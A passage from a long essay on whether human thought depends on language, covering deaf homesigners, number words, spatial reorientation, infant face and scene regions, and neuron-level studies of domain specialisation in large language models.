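Fourth, they reply to the brain scans by suggesting that grammar and the processing of speech sounds become specialised with practice. This specialisation would separate the two from other abilities without making those abilities independent of language. In their example, hearing an object's name can help people see a picture of it that they would otherwise miss, although nobody thinks that seeing is a linguistic process.

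Lupyan and colleagues add that such effects do not make language the medium of thought. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can make some tasks easier, and they doubt that the human species would have been so successful without language to pass knowledge from one generation to the next. The two sides disagree mainly about whether language only delivers information, as a library does, or also gives people ways of representing things that they would otherwise lack.

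### Growing up without a conventional language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign. Some of these children grow up with no sign language and too little hearing to learn speech, and invent their own gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call the gestures homesign and the people who use them homesigners.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, compared four adult homesigners in Nicaragua with six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children at a school in Managua, and with eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling. The homesigners could work out what someone sitting opposite them saw. They also knew that a photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after the experimenter had replaced the toy with a truck.

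The tests of false belief used as few words as possible. In one, each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and discovered that its cookies were fake. The participant could then earn a little money by predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate of four, because the newcomer didn't know its cookies were fake. In the other test, a matchbox contained a key, and participants had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or with a lock.

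| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners had spent their lives among family and friends, so watching other people was apparently not enough for them to pass. But the groups were very small. Seven of the 18 people passed the cookie test, and if passing had nothing to do with a person's group, there would still be about an 11% chance of all four homesigners failing. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed, although they had heard a full language from birth. Gagne and Coppola conclude that language, education or both help people to understand false beliefs. Lack of schooling can't explain the difference between the homesigners and the Spanish speakers, because both groups averaged about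 half a year of school.

Other research in Nicaragua strengthens the case that thought depends on language. Deaf people who joined the signing community later, and learned the language from its first signers, used more verbs for mental states than those signers and did better on false-belief tests. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that learners of the language come to understand false beliefs as their vocabulary for mental states grows. People who develop aphasia as adults usually have no great difficulty with such tests. Lupyan and colleagues infer that language may matter for acquiring the ability to understand false beliefs but not for using it afterwards, as one would expect if language helps the mind develop.

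They also cite a 2013 study of spatial reasoning, in which Dedre Gentner and colleagues reported that deaf children in Istanbul with no conventional language did not use their gestures to describe where things were in relation to one another. A separate group of these children did worse on a spatial matching task than hearing children who had done equally well on another test.

Fedorenko and colleagues reply that people deprived of language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and acquire detailed knowledge of the world. They expect deprivation to do harm, because people learn so much through language, but they think it delays some kinds of reasoning rather than making them impossible. They add that children's language regions are distinct from their reasoning regions by about age four.

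That last point is good evidence that young children do not think in sentences, but much weaker evidence that language does not help build the mind. A four-year-old has had years to learn from other people's words and may store what it learned outside the language network. The homesigners are also an imperfect test of whether language helps build the mind, because their gestures have some grammar, including a way to mark the subject of a sentence. Their difficulties may come from having no community that shares their system, or from missing what such a community would have told them.

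### Number words and exact quantity

Number words are one of the clearest examples of an abstraction that most people learn from others. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. According to Xie and Alanwar, they can match even a large set of objects one for one, but make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were. Fedorenko and Edward Gibson were among the researchers who reported this in 2008, and they later co-wrote the paper arguing that language is mainly for communication.

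Without number words, people can keep track of up to about three separate objects and estimate larger quantities. These estimates vary more as the quantity grows. If their standard deviation is 15% of the true number, an estimate rounded to the nearest whole number will be right about 60% of the time for four objects but only 26% of the time for ten, whereas counting can be exact for both.

Living among people who count does not seem to be enough to overcome this. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found that adult homesigners in Nicaragua, surrounded by people who used numbers, did not reliably hold up the right number of fingers for sets of more than three. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that late access to a first language also harms deaf and hard-of-hearing children's ability to represent small quantities. This is more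 surprising because infants, monkeys and adult homesigners can all keep track of small sets.

Fedorenko and colleagues answer that exact quantity needs a symbol, but not necessarily a linguistic one. The digit "9" represents the same quantity as the word "nine", and people with severe aphasia can still calculate with digits. This is a good argument against the idea that arithmetic takes place in language. But these patients learned digits before they fell ill, probably with the help of number words. Their success shows that people can calculate without number words once they have learned digits, but it doesn't show that a child could grasp exact quantities without either words or digits.

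Number words also help adults while they think. In 2012 Michael Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues gave English speakers a verbal task to keep them from counting, and found that they relied on the same kind of estimation as the Pirahã. A non-verbal task of matched difficulty didn't have this effect. There is evidence, then, that language helps people both develop and use the ability to handle exact quantities, though other symbols might serve the same purpose.

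### Named categories

Studies of deprived children cannot easily separate the effect of having words from the effect of being told things. Experiments on categories come closer, because researchers can give everyone the same information and vary only the names.

In 2007 Gary Lupyan and colleagues asked people to learn which imaginary aliens to approach and which to avoid, and told them after each choice whether it was right. Some people also saw or heard a made-up name for the alien's type. The names gave them no extra information, but they learned faster than the others. In 2020 Martin Zettersten and Lupyan reported seven experiments in which people learned categories more easily when the relevant colours or shapes were easy to name. People can test the idea that "the red ones go together" more easily than the same idea about a shade with no common name.

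Words can affect perception as well as learning. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the shades had different names. The advantage disappeared when people did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one.

Using words can also make people worse at a task. A written description captures only part of how a face looks, and writing one can make the face harder to recognise later. When 31 laboratories repeated the original experiment but had people write the description straight after watching a film, correct identifications fell by only 4 percentage points. They fell by 16 points when 22 laboratories kept the original 20-minute wait before the description. Language can therefore influence face recognition even though the two use different brain regions.

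The evidence from aphasia is less consistent. Lupyan and colleagues cite a finding that people with aphasia have trouble grouping things by a single feature, such as putting cherries with bricks because of their colour. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yael Benn and others, who found this problem in some people with severe difficulty finding words but not in aphasia generally. When healthy people sorted objects in a scanner, the multiple demand network was active but the language regions showed little activity. Benn's group suggested that patients who cannot sort by colour may have damage to regions for cognitive control.

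The scans make it unlikely that people must put a category into words to use it. They don't explain why a redundant name speeds up learning, or why people learn nameable colours faster. Those results are the best evidence that words do more than convey information, although faster learning is a modest effect compared with the claimed transformation of the mind by language.

### The room with one blue wall

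The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and the philosopher Peter Carruthers have proposed a more ambitious theory of what language contributes. If the mind contains specialised systems, one for the shape of a room and another for the colours of objects, something has to combine their information, and on this theory language does. A phrase such as "left of the blue wall" joins a direction to a colour, and grammar allows a speaker to combine words about almost anything. The brain regions would still be separate, but people would need language to bring together the information from them.

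The theory grew out of experiments on disorientated animals. In 1986 Ken Cheng showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, took them out and disorientated them, then put them back to search. In a rectangular box, if one corner has a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, so does the diagonally opposite corner. The rats searched both the correct corner and the one opposite about equally often, even though they could have used differences in brightness, pattern and smell to identify the correct one.

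Linda Hermer and Spelke found the same behaviour in children aged 18 to 24 months. A parent covered the child's eyes and turned the child around in a small white room with one short blue wall. The children then searched for a hidden toy in the correct corner and the opposite corner equally often. Adults searched the correct corner. The table gives the share of searches each strategy should produce.

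| Information used | Right corner | Diagonally opposite corner | Other corner on the same short wall | Remaining corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Room's shape | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Wall's colour | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) tested whether adults need language to combine the two. Sixteen students repeated recorded newspaper articles word for word as they listened. Meanwhile, they watched an experimenter hide some keys, closed their eyes and turned around at least ten times. They then searched like the rats and toddlers, mostly in the correct corner and the one opposite. When they no longer had to speak, they usually chose the correct corner.

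Another 16 students clapped along to a changing rhythm instead. Clapping also made them less accurate than usual, but they still chose the correct corner most of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers hid a sticker directly behind one of the short walls and later moved both walls out of the room. People who had been repeating speech throughout nearly always picked the wall of the correct colour. They had evidently noticed and remembered the colour, so Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that speaking had stopped them from combining it with the room's shape.

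They also checked whether clapping was simply easier than repeating speech. In a separate visual search task, people who followed a rhythm were slightly slower than people who repeated speech, so speech does not seem to have been the harder distraction. But each condition had only five people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Evidence from children supported the same conclusion. Children began to find things to the left or right of the coloured wall at about six, when many also began to use the words "left" and "right". Among children aged five to seven, success was related to saying phrases with these words, not to age, non-verbal IQ or vocabulary size. Still, both skills might depend on something else that develops at the same age.

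### Why the link theory is in trouble

Animals without language can combine shape and colour. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, review experiments in which chicks, pigeons, fish and monkeys did so. Supporters of the theory reply that these animals had a lot of training, which may have taught them another way to solve the problem. That reply doesn't explain why children aged 17 to 24 months, who could hardly have described a toy as "left of the blue wall", also used the coloured wall when researchers made the room four times as large.

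Ratliff and Newcombe also repeated the experiment on adults. The original participants had been told only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Given the same vague instructions, 19 students used the blue wall less while repeating speech, but still more than chance would predict. Another 19 students learned in advance that they would have to find a hidden object, and had a practice trial. For them, repeating speech made no significant difference.

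In a second experiment, 16 students pictured a block letter and mentally moved around its corners, saying "yes" or "no" to whether each was at an edge. While doing this, they did no better in the room with the blue wall than in an all-white room. The spatial task interfered more than repeating speech did, though the difference was only just significant. Ratliff and Newcombe suggest that repeating speech may disrupt spatial thinking that doesn't involve words.

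Their experiments do not rule out a role for language. The letter task involved language because it used spoken answers and verbal categories. People did the practice trial without any distraction, so they had a chance to notice the wall and put a plan into words beforehand. Language might therefore help someone discover that the wall is useful without being necessary for using it. In that case, language would help people join two kinds of knowledge but would not be the only way to do so.

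People with aphasia provide a more direct test because researchers don't have to distract them. Judith Bek and others found that people with severe aphasia could still orient themselves, which Fedorenko and colleagues cite as evidence against the theory. Together with the results from animals and toddlers, this makes it very unlikely that combining shape and colour requires language. A defender of the theory could argue that other combinations do, such as physical facts with moral ones, but the room experiment was supposed to be the clear example.

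### Passing information out of the language network

Casto and colleagues, who include Fedorenko and Kanwisher, ask the reverse question of how far understanding language depends on the rest of the brain. They propose that the language network extracts only a shallow meaning, based on how people use words, and that deep understanding requires it to pass information to regions that build models of minds, objects and places, or to regions for perception and movement. They call this transfer "exportation".

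The sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first but doesn't make sense. A system that checked only whether familiar words fitted together in a familiar way might well accept it. The language network responds as strongly to grammatical nonsense as to sensible sentences, which suggests that it does little to check sentences against the world.

On this account, the language network always processes a sentence first and may then send information to other brain regions. It should be more likely to do so when the story is long, the listener is interested or a question requires an answer. The network might send information only to the relevant region, or to every region, each of which may or may not respond. No current method can record from enough of the human brain, with enough precision in time and place, to distinguish these possibilities.

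Many studies have found activity outside the language network when people read or listen. Casto and colleagues set three conditions for counting this activity as strong evidence of exportation.

1. The region should have a specific function. Activity in the fusiform face area would suggest that a reader is picturing a face, while activity in a region with many functions could mean almost anything.
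2. Researchers should find the region separately in each person with a localiser.
3. Language should raise the region's activity above its resting level, ideally by about as much as its other preferred inputs do.

The third condition excludes some results that look impressive at first. Suppose a region's signal falls 0.2% below its resting level during a story about a journey and 0.5% below it during a story about a friendship. The region distinguishes the two stories, but it is hard to argue that it is doing essential work when it is less active than at rest during both. Casto and colleagues don't entirely rule out that it is, since a pattern of activity can carry information even when its average is low.

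| What the words describe | Where the information might go | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's beliefs | Theory of mind network | Strong: it responds to stories about beliefs, even when readers have no question to answer |
| The behaviour of objects | Frontal and parietal regions for physical prediction | Growing: they respond more to verbal problems about objects than to ones about people |
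| Places and routes | Scene regions | Preliminary |
| Actions | Motor regions | Disputed: some findings depend on the task and others have failed to replicate |
| Faces | Fusiform face area | Unknown for ordinary descriptions, although deliberate imagining activates it |

A brain region could be strongly active without being necessary for understanding. A reader might picture a face only after understanding the sentence, or might try to picture a room and fail. Patients with brain damage could provide a better test. If the proposal is right, people who lose their sense of direction after damage to the retrosplenial region should also understand less of a spoken description of a route, even when their grammar and vocabulary are normal.

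Testing the proposal requires a way to measure understanding without looking at the brain, and Casto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one. Without such a measure, the proposal could become true by definition, because "deep" understanding would mean whatever occurs outside the language network. The evidence so far supports the proposal well for understanding other people's beliefs, but for everything else it remains mostly a set of predictions.

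### Step 3 and the three senses of "reducible"

Step 3 is the claim that human intelligence is not reducible to language processing. This is well supported if "reducible to" means "identical to". People can reason after losing most of their grammar, and neither Lupyan's group nor Fedorenko's claims that thinking consists of processing sentences. According to one theory, language joins the outputs of other systems, which would make one important kind of thought identical to language processing, but the theory failed in the case designed to show this.

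If step 3 is about *dependence*, it is right about thought in general. Homesigners pass some demanding tests without a conventional language, and infants and many animals solve problems without any language. But some abilities probably do depend on language during childhood. The evidence is best for exact numbers above about three, though other symbols might work in place of language, and it is less certain for reasoning about false beliefs. A person can therefore reason without using the language network even if they developed part of that ability by learning words as a child.

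*Sufficiency* is harder to judge from people. Some people have nearly normal language but impaired reasoning, so a working human language system does not guarantee every other ability. If Casto and colleagues are right, it does not even guarantee a full understanding of what others say. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a more powerful learner could get further from language. Evidence from human brains cannot settle this, because people also learn from their senses and actions.

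## How specialised regions arise in brains and in artificial networks

Step 4 of the argument holds that a language model reproduces only what the language regions do. One reason to believe this is that such a model is built with no part set aside for physics or for other people's feelings. Its weights start out random and its layers have much the same structure. If the brain has specialised regions only because evolution put them there, a network that didn't evolve should lack them. But if a general learner can develop specialised parts by itself, this is no longer a reason to accept step 4.

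### Infants' responses to faces and scenes

If face regions are inborn, young babies should have them. To test this, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, scanned swaddled babies while playing them lullabies and showing them films of faces, bodies, toys and landscapes. They collected usable scans from 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months. For the main test, they chose the most face-responsive voxels using some scans and measured the responses of those voxels in others, and 33 infants provided enough data for this.

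In babies, the voxels selected near the position of the adult fusiform face area responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes, even in the younger half of the sample, aged roughly two to five months. Near the occipital face area, only the older babies responded selectively to faces, although that region is hard to find even in adults. Voxels chosen in the same way from the early visual cortex, as a check, were not selective for faces.

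Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, found no such response in the youngest of the 45 infants they tested. They used scalp electrodes and a rapid series of pictures much like the one Rossion's group showed to epilepsy patients. The brains of babies aged three to four months clearly responded to the pictures in general, but not distinctly to faces. A distinct response to faces appeared at four to six months, and responses to limbs and corridors appeared only at six to eight months.

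The two studies conflict less than they seem to, and mainly over babies under four months. Kosakowski's younger group included babies of four months and over, who may have produced much of its face response. The two studies also used different images. Yan and colleagues showed grey still pictures on a patterned background, closely matched for brightness and contrast, while Kosakowski's films had colour and movement, which could make faces easier for a baby to notice but could also produce part of the response themselves.

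Adults carry babies around for months before the babies can move by themselves, which raises the question of whether scene regions need the experience of moving independently to develop. Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* by scanning 32 infants aged two to nine months, 22 of whom could not yet crawl or get around in any other way. Parents confirmed that they could not for 13 of the 22. The researchers assumed it for the other nine, who were younger than any mobile baby reported in a survey of 222 parents.

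In these 22 infants, all three scene regions responded more to films of scenes than to other films. Scene regions can therefore become selective before babies crawl, though babies may still need visual experience of their surroundings. From the survey, Kamps and colleagues estimated that the younger half of their sample, with an average age of 3.7 months, had spent about 147 hours moving while facing forwards. Simple visual features also explained part of the response. When the researchers removed the signal that the scene regions shared with the early visual cortex, the preference for scenes shrank, and in the smaller of their two samples it was no longer significant.

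O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 101 babies at about two months old as they looked at pictures of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees and shopping carts. Pictures of the same kind of thing produced more similar patterns of activity on the underside of the brain than pictures of different kinds, even after the researchers allowed for size, colour and two measures of shape. The researchers left faces out, so the result doesn't settle the dispute about face regions.

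O’Doherty and colleagues also compared the babies' brains with an artificial network. The patterns in the babies' brains matched the network better after it was trained on photographs than before, whether or not the photographs had labels. The features that separate categories in a baby's brain are therefore the kind a network can learn from pictures. The researchers leave open whether babies have these features at birth or learn them in their first two months. A study of two-month-olds cannot easily settle this, because babies that age have already spent many hours looking at the world.

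### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

A more direct test is to raise an animal that never sees a face. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) did this with three macaques. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, which the three could still hear and smell. The three macaques had toys, moving fur-covered surrogates to cling to and several play sessions a day, so they did not lack stimulation in general.

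Monkeys raised normally had four or five stable face patches by about 200 days of age. The three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, but they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and a normal map of the visual field. They also had more hand-selective voxels than the normally raised monkeys, 311 on average compared with 202. Eye tracking and activity in the primary visual cortex gave no sign that the deprived monkeys had ignored the faces during the scans.

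Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, report that when the monkeys later lived with others and saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of monkeys raised normally. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that face regions develop regardless of what an animal sees. But the experiment doesn't prove that experience creates these regions, because inborn ones might fade without use. Arcaro and colleagues allow for both possibilities, concluding that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face regions.

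Some evidence also suggests that monkeys know something about faces before they see any. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, but Arcaro's three monkeys preferred to look at hands. A rough tendency to look at faces may therefore be inborn, at least in some monkeys, and may weaken if they see no faces. This tendency would not in itself mean that monkeys are born with a patch of cortex specialised for faces.

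Monkeys may be an imperfect guide to people. Face patches appear in normally raised macaques late in their first year, which Kosakowski and colleagues compare to a human age of about three, but human babies seem to have a selective response to faces within months of birth.

### People born blind and people who learn to read

Kosakowski and colleagues cite evidence that the fusiform response to faces is partly preserved in people born blind, and Kamps and colleagues cite similar evidence for scenes. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues scanned blind volunteers while they felt 3D-printed models. A region of the fusiform gyrus, close to where sighted people have the face area, responded more strongly to model faces than to models of other things.

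These volunteers had never seen, but they had a lifetime's experience of faces from touching them and hearing voices. Their face region evidently became selective without sight, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, drawn from the monkeys, that such a region needs *visual* experience. Perhaps the two species differ, or perhaps touch and hearing can train the region when it receives no signals from the eyes.

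The brain region that responds strongly to text in readers is the clearest case of a specialised region that cannot have evolved for its function. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Yet the region is in much the same place from one reader to the next. Arcaro and Livingstone report that people who cannot read lack this region. They also describe young monkeys that developed patches for human symbols after learning to tell the symbols apart. Children who had played a lot of Pokémon had areas selective for its characters.

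Learning can therefore produce a category-selective region for something no ancestor ever saw, but learning doesn't explain why the word region appears in nearly the same place in everyone. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin, Kanwisher and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections between each child's visual cortex and the rest of the brain at five predicted where the word region would be at eight, so something about the location was already in place before the region began responding to words.

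### Three accounts of their origin

Researchers disagree about what a baby's brain starts with. On the simplest account, evolution has supplied regions for categories that mattered to our ancestors, such as faces, bodies and places. This account explains why babies respond to these categories so early. Kosakowski and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the differences between people in how their fusiform face areas respond are inherited.

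On a second account, evolution supplies only the connections between brain areas. A patch of cortex becomes the face region, on this view, because it is linked from the start to areas that process information about people, and another becomes the word region because it is linked to language areas. O'Doherty and colleagues cite evidence that regions that later specialise in a category have their long-range connections from early infancy. Touch could use the same connections as sight, which would explain the results from people born blind.

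Arcaro and Livingstone argue that even less is built in. In their account, a newborn's visual cortex contains maps of the visual field but no categories, and specialised regions then form as follows.

1. Parts of the map for the centre of the field have small receptive fields, so they respond best to fine detail and tight curves. Parts for the edges respond best to large, straight shapes.
2. Infants look directly at faces, which therefore fall on the central part of the map. The walls and floor of a room extend into the outer parts.
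3. Repeated activity adjusts the cells in each part to whatever they receive most often.
4. Because infants share the same map and look at things in similar ways, the regions end up in similar places.

The first step relies on cells like those Hubel and Wiesel found in monkeys, which respond less when a line is too long. A cell that prefers short lines also tends to prefer curves, because a curve soon bends away from the cell's preferred angle. The word region fits this account too, since people have to look directly at text to read it.

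| Finding | Inborn categories | Inborn connections | Early map shaped by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies respond to faces and scenes within months | Expected | Expected | Possible if babies learn quickly |
| Monkeys that saw no faces lacked face patches | Possible if unused regions fade | Possible if connections need suitable input | Expected |
| People born blind have face responses | Expected | Expected | Hard to explain |
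| Readers have a region for words | Unexplained | Expected | Expected |

Inborn categories cannot be the whole explanation, because they do not account for the word region. The account based on maps fits the evidence from sighted animals well but has difficulty explaining the evidence from blind people, who have never looked at a face. It must also explain why infants look at faces so much. If they have an inborn preference for face-like shapes, some knowledge of faces is built in. Inborn connections fit the four findings best, partly because the account is flexible about what the connections need in order to work. The accounts can also be combined, since a map of the visual field is itself a product of connections.

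The most important point for step 4 is that learning produces much of the specialisation on any plausible account. But a baby's brain starts with some structure, even if only a map and some long-range connections, and specialisation may depend on it. Artificial networks let researchers test a learner that starts with much less.

### Networks trained on pictures

In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on faces, on objects or on both, without reserving any part of the networks for either. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, so the two tasks seem to need different features. Networks trained on both divided into two largely separate systems, although they could have used the same units for both tasks throughout. Disabling the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and disabling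 those that mattered most for objects did the reverse.

This shows that training can divide a uniform network into specialised parts. But the researchers chose the tasks and labelled every training picture as a particular person or kind of object, so the division into two tasks was in effect built into the training. Babies and language models don't get such labels.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tried the equivalent of Arcaro's experiment in a network by removing every picture containing a face from its training set. Face-selective units still appeared, although they were less selective than usual, and the network was not significantly worse at categorising faces or telling them apart. Presumably the features it had learned from other things were good enough for faces. The monkeys deprived of faces did not develop a comparable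 face region, so a network of this kind is not a reliable model of how a monkey's brain develops.

### Language units in language models

Brains and image networks provide only indirect evidence about step 4, which concerns networks trained on text. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for specialised units in language models using the same test that locates the language network in people, which compares responses to sentences and non-words. Disabling the units it identified severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

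If the strictest reading of step 4 were correct, a language model would consist almost entirely of such language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore also tried localisers for reasoning and for thinking about other minds. They found specialised units in some models but not in others. As in the brain, a strong response doesn't prove that a unit helps to solve the problem.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked instead for the neurons (simple units inside a transformer's layers) that affect a model's answers. Fedorenko is one of the four researchers, and the study tests whether models divide up their work as her group and others have found the brain does.

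### How attribution patching works

The method starts with pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. In one pair, the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". One could test a neuron by running the model on the first version, giving that neuron the activation it had on the second, and checking whether the probability of "are" relative to "is" changes. But the models in the study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, and each neuron would need a separate run for every problem.

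Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The model processes both versions, and the software records how active each neuron was. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, then shows how much the model's preference would change if each neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron's score is

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

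where $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The last term is the slope, or the change in preference per unit of activation. Three invented neurons show why the score needs both parts.

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
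| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Only neuron A both distinguishes "keys" from "key" and affects the answer. Neuron B distinguishes them as well as A does but has no effect on the answer, while neuron C affects the answer but hardly distinguishes them. A localiser based on activity alone would have picked A and B equally.

The score is an approximation because it assumes the slope stays constant over the whole change in activation. Han and colleagues also calculated it only at the last position before the answer, so the method could miss neurons that contributed earlier in the sentence.

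### Forty-six tasks and six models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains. The eight language tasks tested grammar, word endings and word meanings. The 20 formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. The nine physical tasks included predicting whether an object would float or sink, and the nine social tasks involved working out what someone felt, believed or wanted. The six models had 24 to 123 billion weights and came from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. They were released in 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind today's strongest models, but they answered most of the problems correctly.

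For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains.

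These percentages understate how many neurons the tasks share. If each task has a list of 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share 457 of them, or nearly a quarter of each list. An overlap of 3.0% means they share about 117. Two lists drawn at random from two million neurons would share only about two. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but far fewer than tasks from the same domain.

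The division was also sharpest among the most important neurons. Overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. The models seem to have small specialised groups of neurons within a much larger population that many tasks share. Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, with some of the language neurons in earlier ones, so the groups are not separate patches like the regions of the cortex.

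### Disabling the neurons

Han and colleagues disabled the top neurons for one task and measured accuracy on another, because an overlap between lists doesn't prove that the neurons on them affect performance. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
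|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate social system is weaker than for the other three. Disabling the neurons used for grammar and word meaning barely affected performance in the other domains. This language result matters most for step 4, because if a model could do only what the language regions do, one would expect its work on physical and formal problems to rely on those neurons.

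In this test, the researchers gave each chosen neuron the activation it would have had on the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Calling this "disabling" is slightly misleading, because a brain injury removes a region's contribution without supplying a false one. In one of the models, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation, which is closer to an injury. The losses within a domain then fell to between 1.5 and 8.5 points. These were much smaller than 25.9 points, but still larger than the losses across domains, which stayed below one point in these tests.

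The researchers also set a larger group of neurons to zero and asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model gave the right explanation in faulty grammar, while without its physical reasoning neurons, it gave a wrong explanation in good grammar. This resembles the double dissociations in patients, and Plaut's network is a reason to be cautious about inferring separate modules here, as it is with patients.

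### Why a network might divide up its work

One explanation for specialised regions in the brain is that they save energy. Active neurons use a lot of it, so a brain that needs only a few of them for each task uses less. That can't explain specialisation in these artificial networks, since nothing in their training penalises using more neurons. The need to save energy may still contribute to specialisation in the brain, but specialisation seems able to arise without it.

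Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups of neurons prevent interference between skills. Suppose arithmetic and grammar depend on the same weight, and a training example in arithmetic raises it. The model gets better at arithmetic but may get worse at grammar, until an example in grammar lowers the weight. With separate weights, it can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Separate neurons also help when a text needs several kinds of reasoning at once. For instance, to predict the end of a detective story, a model may have to keep track of the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet.

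This is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't test it. Doing so would require training models that differ in how much their tasks interfere and checking whether more interference leads to more specialisation.

### The comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical problems mention materials and liquids, while social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond only to the topic of a text could therefore produce the same four groups. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with the small version of GPT-2, an older model with 124 million weights. They reasoned that GPT-2 can represent what the words mean but can't solve most of the problems.

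A model counted as correct only if it chose the right answer on both versions of a problem, and guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. GPT-2 scored 77% on the language tasks, but 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below chance because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

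The result fits the idea that the separate groups arise along with the ability to solve the problems, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Attribution patching finds neurons that move the model from one answer to the other. If a model gives the same answer to both versions, the method has little to find, so clear groups would be unlikely in any case. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and a larger model could have a richer grasp of topics as well as better reasoning.

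A separate check is more convincing. The researchers grouped the tasks by similarity of wording and by neuron overlap, then compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best measure of wording scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for similar wording. Some of the overlap may still come from the question format, because seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two solved examples.

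### How closely the models match the brain

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain. They assigned each task to a domain according to the brain network they expected it to engage. However, they acknowledge that researchers have not tested many of the tasks in a brain scanner, so for those tasks the models match only a well-informed prediction about the brain.

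Logic is the most doubtful case. The study groups syllogisms with arithmetic and code under the multiple demand network, but when Kean's group scanned people, hard syllogisms did not engage that network more than easy ones. If deduction depends on other brain regions, any neurons the models use for both syllogisms and arithmetic mark a difference from the brain. This matters less for step 4, which requires only that language be separate from everything else.

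After training all six models to predict the next token, their developers had also trained them to follow instructions. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which this extra training left a model's circuits largely unchanged, so next-token prediction probably produced most of the specialisation. They did not check this by running the 46 tasks on the versions without the instruction training.

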